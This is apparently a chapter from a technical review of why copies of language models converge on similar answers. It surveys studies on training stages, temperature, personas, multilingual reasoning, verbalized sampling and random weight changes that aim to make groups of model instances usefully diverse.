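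Increasing group size from three members to seven reduced the score per member from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. A discussion ends in one proposal however many members it has, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to group size, though Chen and colleagues treat the result as a loss of efficiency.

Within a single discussion, ideas grew more varied from round to round, but separate groups arrived at similar proposals. Two changes helped. When members wrote down ideas independently before talking, their groups began with the most variety. Groups that split into smaller subgroups kept criticising one another's ideas for longer.

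Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the interaction, rather than a weakness in the model, causes the collapse. Their results with GPT-5.1 complicate this, because its proposals stayed in the same narrow region under every structure and set of personas they tried. A better process can preserve the variety in a model's outputs, but it may not add much.

### Overlapping training data

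Developers train a model in stages, each of which could make outputs more alike. *Pretraining* on a huge amount of text produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on examples of requests and good answers. Further training uses preferences between answers and, often, rewards for answers that a program can check.

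Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so they may pick up the same favourites during pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether base models already have such favourites. When they simply asked for the end of a sentence that began "time is", the base model Llama 3.1 8B gave varied metaphors. When the text before it began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's answer might, each base model tended to settle on one image:

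| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

The three models come from different developers but agree completely on doubt and language and nearly agree on hope.

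Fortier and colleagues then instruction-tuned the Llama base model themselves on about 1,000 examples. None of the examples was a metaphor about the five topics, but the model still developed clear favourites for most of them. Adding one example that used the model's existing favourite raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an implausible image, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. Teaching it a food metaphor for time took five to seven copies of the same example.

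This is good evidence that pretraining creates favourites and that instruction tuning mainly brings them out, although the experiment covered only metaphors and one small base model. It doesn't prove that models agree because their training data overlaps. An early analysis by Fortier and colleagues found that how often an image appears in the training text doesn't by itself predict whether a model will favour it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models agree because they share data or were trained on text that other models wrote, but developers keep the details of their training data secret.

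### Preference training

In preference training, people or models compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the judges slightly favour familiar answers, training can turn this into a strong preference. In the standard formulation, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

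Suppose a model compares time to a river 40% of the time, and river metaphors get a reward 0.2 higher than the others. With β = 0.1, training multiplies their probability by e², or about 7.4, relative to the rest. Their share rises to 0.4 × 7.4 / (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6) = 83%, though the judges only slightly preferred them.

Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion by collecting 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. The scores from *reward models*, which stand in for human judges during training, matched human ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good. This suggests that reward models favour some answers over others that are just as good. But some drop in agreement was inevitable, because removing the clearly better and worse responses leaves smaller differences to predict.

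Evidence is mixed on how much each stage of training makes outputs more alike. Fortier and colleagues compared versions of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models saved after each stage. After instruction tuning, a single model's answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and preference training raised it only modestly. By Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline, answers with different ideas would score 0.7. Qiu and colleagues used the same two families to measure the distance between different models, which fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference training.

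Preference training may therefore do more to make different models alike than to make each one repeat itself. The Allen Institute for AI developed both families, though, and models trained by unrelated companies might not converge as much.

Losing variety may do little harm if most of the lost answers were bad. As Qiu and colleagues report, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference training can reduce variety overall without reducing it among high-quality answers. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found that the stage at which variety collapses depends on the training data and methods, which may explain why studies disagree.

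### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

In the last stage of training, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, and this makes successful attempts more likely. A method the model already uses often will succeed often and receive more reinforcement, while a rare method may never appear during training. The model can then become more reliable but less varied.

Training can lower coverage over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

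| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average coverage with 100 attempts | 93% | 55% |

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* describes this pattern in real models. The pattern matters most to a group that makes many attempts and has a reliable verifier. A user who runs the model only once is better off with the trained model.

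However, a base model's lead across many attempts may come partly from lucky guesses, and training doesn't always reduce coverage. If the model finds a rare solution even once during training, reinforcement can make it common. GPT-5.4 Pro solved more of Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems in a single run than GPT-5 did in 32 runs. The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, but the comparison shows that later training can widen the range of problems a model solves as well as narrow it.

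On open-ended requests, this stage seems to have a small effect. It raised similarity within the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models only slightly and reduced the distance between them from 0.172 to 0.164. Deng and colleagues suspect that the growing emphasis on reliability and following instructions explains why GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were so alike, but they did not test this.

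## Ways to make instances usefully different

A developer can make instances differ by changing their prompts, sampling, weights or the material they read. The change is worth making only if the group's result improves despite any loss in the quality of individual instances. Greater variety in the outputs doesn't show that the result has improved. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, giving instances different personas varied their outputs more than mixing models did but hardly changed accuracy.

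The baseline for each method is a group that uses the same budget for plain repeated sampling, and it is hard to beat. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared seven ways of using extra tokens, such as having a small model criticise and revise its own answer, with a vote over independent answers that used the same number of tokens. None of the seven beat the vote on either of two benchmarks with either of two models, and in six comparisons the method did significantly worse than the vote.

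### More variety for a search than for a vote

The right amount of variety depends on how the group picks its final answer. Suppose a developer rewrites a prompt so that 50 instances try more unusual methods. On an easy question, the share of right answers falls from 60% to 35%, while the share making the same mistake rises from 20% to 40%. On a hard question, the share of right answers rises from 1% to 5%, but a wrong answer is still the most common.

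| | Result of a vote | Chance of at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, old prompt | Almost always right | Almost 100% |
| Easy question, new prompt | Usually wrong | Almost 100% |
| Hard question, old prompt | Almost always wrong | 39% |
| Hard question, new prompt | Almost always wrong | 92% |

The new prompt makes the vote worse, but it is much better for a search with a reliable verifier, because the search needs only one good attempt. If the verifier sometimes approves wrong answers, the best amount of variety is lower, because each extra wrong attempt is another one the verifier might approve.

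### Temperature and varied examples

Raising the temperature is an easy but crude way to add variety. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied why in 14 models. At a typical step in a story, a few sensible tokens have most of the probability. Many other sensible tokens have very little, and they are mixed in with tokens that would spoil the text. A higher temperature takes probability away from the most likely tokens, but much of it goes to the bad ones.

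Cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't solve the problem, because any cutoff strict enough to exclude the bad ones also excludes many good ones. The losses multiply over a long text. If each of 20 steps rules out 10% of the good continuations, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the good texts remain possible. Larger models ranked good tokens above bad ones only slightly more reliably than smaller models did. These measurements are of single texts, which another model judged acceptable or not, so they don't show how temperature affects a group's accuracy.

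Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, measured that directly. Five instances of Llama 3.1 8B read 1,000 restaurant reviews and predicted how many stars each reviewer gave. Each instance saw a different example of a review with its rating, and the group's answer was the median of the five predictions. In one version the examples were random. In the other, a program sorted 18,000 reviews into five clusters by meaning and took the most central review from each. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each of the five star ratings:

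| Examples | Temperature | Average member | Best member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.591 | 0.596 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.550 | 0.591 |
| Representative | 0.8 | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| Representative | 1.5 | 0.485 | 0.623 | 0.636 |

With representative examples, the higher temperature made the average member worse but raised the group's score by 14.2%. One member predicted only 27.5% of the ratings correctly, yet the group got 76.2% right, because a median ignores extreme values. With random examples, the extra variety only made up for the drop in quality, and the group's score fell by 0.8%.

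The 14.2% gain is measured from a low starting point, since the representative group at temperature 0.8 did worse than its own best member. Compared with the best group at that temperature, the gain is 6.7%. Niimi also drew only one set of random examples, so another draw might have done better. Every group used five different examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the variation in examples contributed. However, the best group scored 21.1% higher than a prompt containing five examples at once.

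Weaker models tolerate less randomness. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, a vote among answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, was most accurate at a temperature of 0.12. Choosing the best temperature instead of a standard 0.7 would have raised a vote's accuracy by up to 16.9 points for the weaker models in that study, but by at most 4.0 points for the stronger OLMo 3 7B.

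### Reasoning in different languages

A model can write its reasoning in one language and its answer in another. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) started the reasoning with a short phrase in the chosen language, then added an English phrase before the answer. They tested 15 languages with four models and drew 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions.

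When Qwen3 8B reasoned in English, 28.6% of its answers were distinct, or about four in 15. The average for the other languages was 36.0%, and Hebrew reached 41.3%. Using each language once gave 43.7%, or between six and seven in 15. Mixing languages did not always beat the best single language, but a developer who mixes them doesn't need to know which one is best.

Xu and Zhang also found that the model tended to give more varied answers in languages where its internal activity differed more from its activity in English, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. The gain grew with the number of samples, up to the 200 they tried. A judge model rated the quality of answers from other languages only 1.0 to 2.2 points lower out of 100 on average.

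The method also spread answers more widely on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, which is useful for representing a range of views. But a wider spread can make a vote less accurate when a question has one right answer. Xu and Zhang did not test whether mixing languages improves a vote or a search, so their results show only that it adds variety with little loss of quality.

### Personas

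Personas take almost as little effort to set up. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) tested whether they improve accuracy in qualitative coding, in which researchers label passages of text by topic. Two instances read 579 segments of mathematics tutoring sessions and decided which of eight categories, such as encouragement or guiding feedback, applied to each. If they still disagreed after discussing a segment, a third, neutral instance decided.

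The experiment gave each instance an assertive, empathetic or neutral persona, paired instances with matching or different personas, and tested three temperatures. It used six models with 3 to 32 billion weights and produced about 77,000 decisions. Pairs with different personas took longer to agree in four of the six models, so the personas changed how the instances behaved. But they had no significant effect on how well the decisions matched those of human coders.

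Groups also did no better than single instances overall. With Llama 3.2 3B, the group matched the human codes 81.6% of the time and a single instance 85.5%. With DeepSeek-R1 32B, the figures were 90.0% and 89.9%. Borchers and colleagues made 432 comparisons by model, category, persona and temperature. Of the 70 significant differences, 65 favoured the single instance, and the other five all came from one model and one category.

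Agreement with the human codes is a crude measure here because most categories were rare. Based on the frequencies in the study, a coder who never applied any category would have agreed about 92% of the time. The instances also rarely explained themselves. In 150 conversations where the group had corrected an error, they gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns. Personas might have more effect in a group whose members give reasons.

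The choice of persona can affect how varied a model's ideas are. In Deng and colleagues' study of fitness products, sessions with randomly chosen ordinary personas covered 208 combinations of categories, compared with 164 for sessions with the personas of 99 well-known fitness entrepreneurs. Deng and colleagues suggest that texts often mention famous innovators together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. However, each session with an ordinary persona kept returning to the same themes and added new categories more slowly than a session without a persona. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the two kinds of persona produced equally varied first ideas.

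### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized sampling* prompts a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is, instead of asking for one joke. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may differ from the probabilities it uses to choose tokens.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, based the method on a theory of why models repeat themselves. People tend to prefer familiar text, even when it is no better than the alternatives. If the scores that guide preference training include this bias, then

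reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

where α measures the strength of the preference for typical text. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still found the more typical response more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality.

In ideal preference training, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), the new probabilities of equally good answers are then proportional to the old ones raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Lowering the temperature to a third of its value would have the same effect.

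According to Zhang and colleagues, training narrows a model's answers toward the most typical one for each kind of prompt. A request for one joke typically produces a familiar joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes produces a varied list, which can recover some of what the base model learned.

They tested this with poems, stories and jokes. By an embedding measure, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

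| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

One experiment tested whether the variety was useful. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions, another model solved them, and the researchers trained three small models on the results. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three mathematics tests. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%. Questions written in lists of five raised it to 34.3%, and lists that included probabilities raised it to 36.1%. Asking for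 further lists in the same conversation raised it to 37.5%. The varied collection was therefore more useful as a whole, which measures of the text alone could not have shown.

A later test casts doubt on whether the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o and an 8-billion-weight Llama model simple questions with many valid answers, and compared lists of up to 100 answers with and without probabilities. Adding probabilities changed the share of valid answers in the lists by about −6 to +6 percentage points, depending on the model and where the instructions were placed. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse.

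A group could also weight votes by the stated probabilities, but these probabilities are not reliable enough to assume this would help. *Hearsay or Fact* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 gave four candidate answers, each with a probability, instead of one answer. Its probabilities became more accurate on two sets of questions and less accurate on a third.

### Training for variety

Changing the model takes more work than changing the prompt, but it can address the cause of the repetition. Ordinary training on checked answers mostly reinforces the most frequent method, but a developer can give more reward to rare correct solutions and none to wrong answers, however original. Suppose that out of ten attempts at a problem, eight succeed by algebra, one succeeds by geometry and one fails. If the eight algebra solutions share one point and the geometry solution gets a full point, training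 reinforces both methods equally.

*PRISM* (2026) lists several methods of this kind, including rewards for rare outcomes and for differences in meaning. It also warns that adding more solutions per problem to the training data is not enough if training still settles on one of them. For preference training, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality responses, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. These methods best suit a search with a verifier, because they make rare correct solutions more likely to appear. A developer would still have to check that coverage over many attempts rises and that accuracy on a single attempt doesn't fall too far.

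All instances of such a model still share their weights, so they share any false beliefs. Another option is to *fine-tune* copies (train them further) on different data. This makes them slightly different models, so their errors may overlap less. Statisticians have long used a similar method called bagging, in which each model in a group learns from a different sample of the data. Bagging works best when small changes in the data change what a model learns, which may be less true of copies that start with the same extensive pretraining.

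Data from late in training can create specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's fondness for lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. Copies trained on different stories might develop different habits, but they might not make different mistakes on factual questions, which is what a vote depends on.

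Researchers can also edit a model's weights directly to encourage unusual ideas. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusted selected weights and reduced a model's repetition by 2.4% in sentence-length answers and 5.5% in paragraph-length ones. These effects are small and were measured only in the text.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that even random changes can help. Their method has three steps:

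1. Add a small random number to every weight of a model, and repeat this to make up to 5,000 different versions.
2. Test each version on a small set of questions with known answers.
3. Keep the best 50 and let them vote on new questions.

Some gains were very large, such as Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown. With the same training compute, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although it needs 50 runs to answer each question and the models trained with reinforcement learning used one. Larger models had more versions that improved, and versions that improved on one task often got worse at others. Gan and Isola concluded that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists.

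Some of the improvement came from answer formatting. Qwen2.5 3B reached 86.7% on school mathematics (GSM8K). Of that score, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the marking program rejected, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* reproduced the gains and then tested whether they depend on the weights. In its alternative, the weights stay the same and each member gets a fixed random adjustment to the score of every token. For example, one member might always be slightly more likely to write "therefore". The developer picks the best 50 members and takes a vote, as before. The table shows the results for OLMo 3 7B, including a plain vote among 50 samples at temperature 0.7:

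| | One run | Plain vote | Changed weights | Changed token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% |

The changed weights were chosen from 5,000 versions, but the changed token scores from only 1,000. When both were chosen from 5,000, their results were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations. Most of the gain over one run therefore came from voting, which needs neither changed weights nor test questions.

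Choosing the best members matters more for weak models. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, a plain vote reached at most 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for changed weights. The comparison stopped at models with 7 billion weights, so larger models might also gain something from changed weights that changed scores can't provide.

Random changes may be more useful when instances also read one another's answers, as altered versions of a model did in discussions run by Zhao and colleagues.

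### Different evidence

A persona, another language or a random change can bring out something a model knows but rarely mentions, though it can't supply a fact the model never learned. If training left the model with a false belief, most versions of the prompt will lead to the same mistake. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For 40% to 79% of the questions, repeated answers after preference training all had the same meaning. Some of those answers will have been right, but more samples would do little to correct the wrong ones.

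Giving instances different evidence can change the answer because evidence depends on the facts. Suppose a software library has renamed a function since a model's training, and the model gives the old name 90% of the time. If we treat this as odds of 9 to 1 that the old name is still correct, rewording the question shouldn't change those odds, because it provides no evidence about whether the name has changed. But suppose one instance runs the code and gets an error message that is 50 times as likely if the name has changed as if it hasn't. The odds become 50 to 9 in favour of a change, a probability of about 85%.

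Giving instances separate documents can also make their errors more independent. Suppose each document is right 80% of the time and each instance answers according to its document. If three instances read the same document, they are all right or all wrong, so a majority vote is right 80% of the time. If they read three documents with independent errors, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. This works only if the documents come from different sources, because three news articles based on the same press release are little better than one.

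Giving instances different tools or approaches helps in a similar way. Park and colleagues' teams assigned approaches by having agents claim them. One instance could solve a probability puzzle by algebra while another writes a program that simulates it 100,000 times. The simulation's result depends on the program's rules, not on the answer the model expects, so it can expose a mistake in the algebra. But if both instances misread the puzzle, the program will simulate the wrong problem. Assigning different approaches is therefore most useful when each one leads to a result the agents can test.

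Experiments by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and Anthropic split the evidence among instances, and the facts that the instances shared gave a wrong impression. A single instance with all the facts usually overcame that impression, but most groups did not. When the evidence is short enough, it may therefore be better to put it all in one instance's prompt.

But in those experiments the wrong impression came from the prompt, and a belief learned in training may be harder to change. A direct test would start with questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way. It would then compare reworded prompts, personas, one shared document and several separate documents, using the same number of tokens for each. If the theory is right, only the groups with documents should do much better than a single run.
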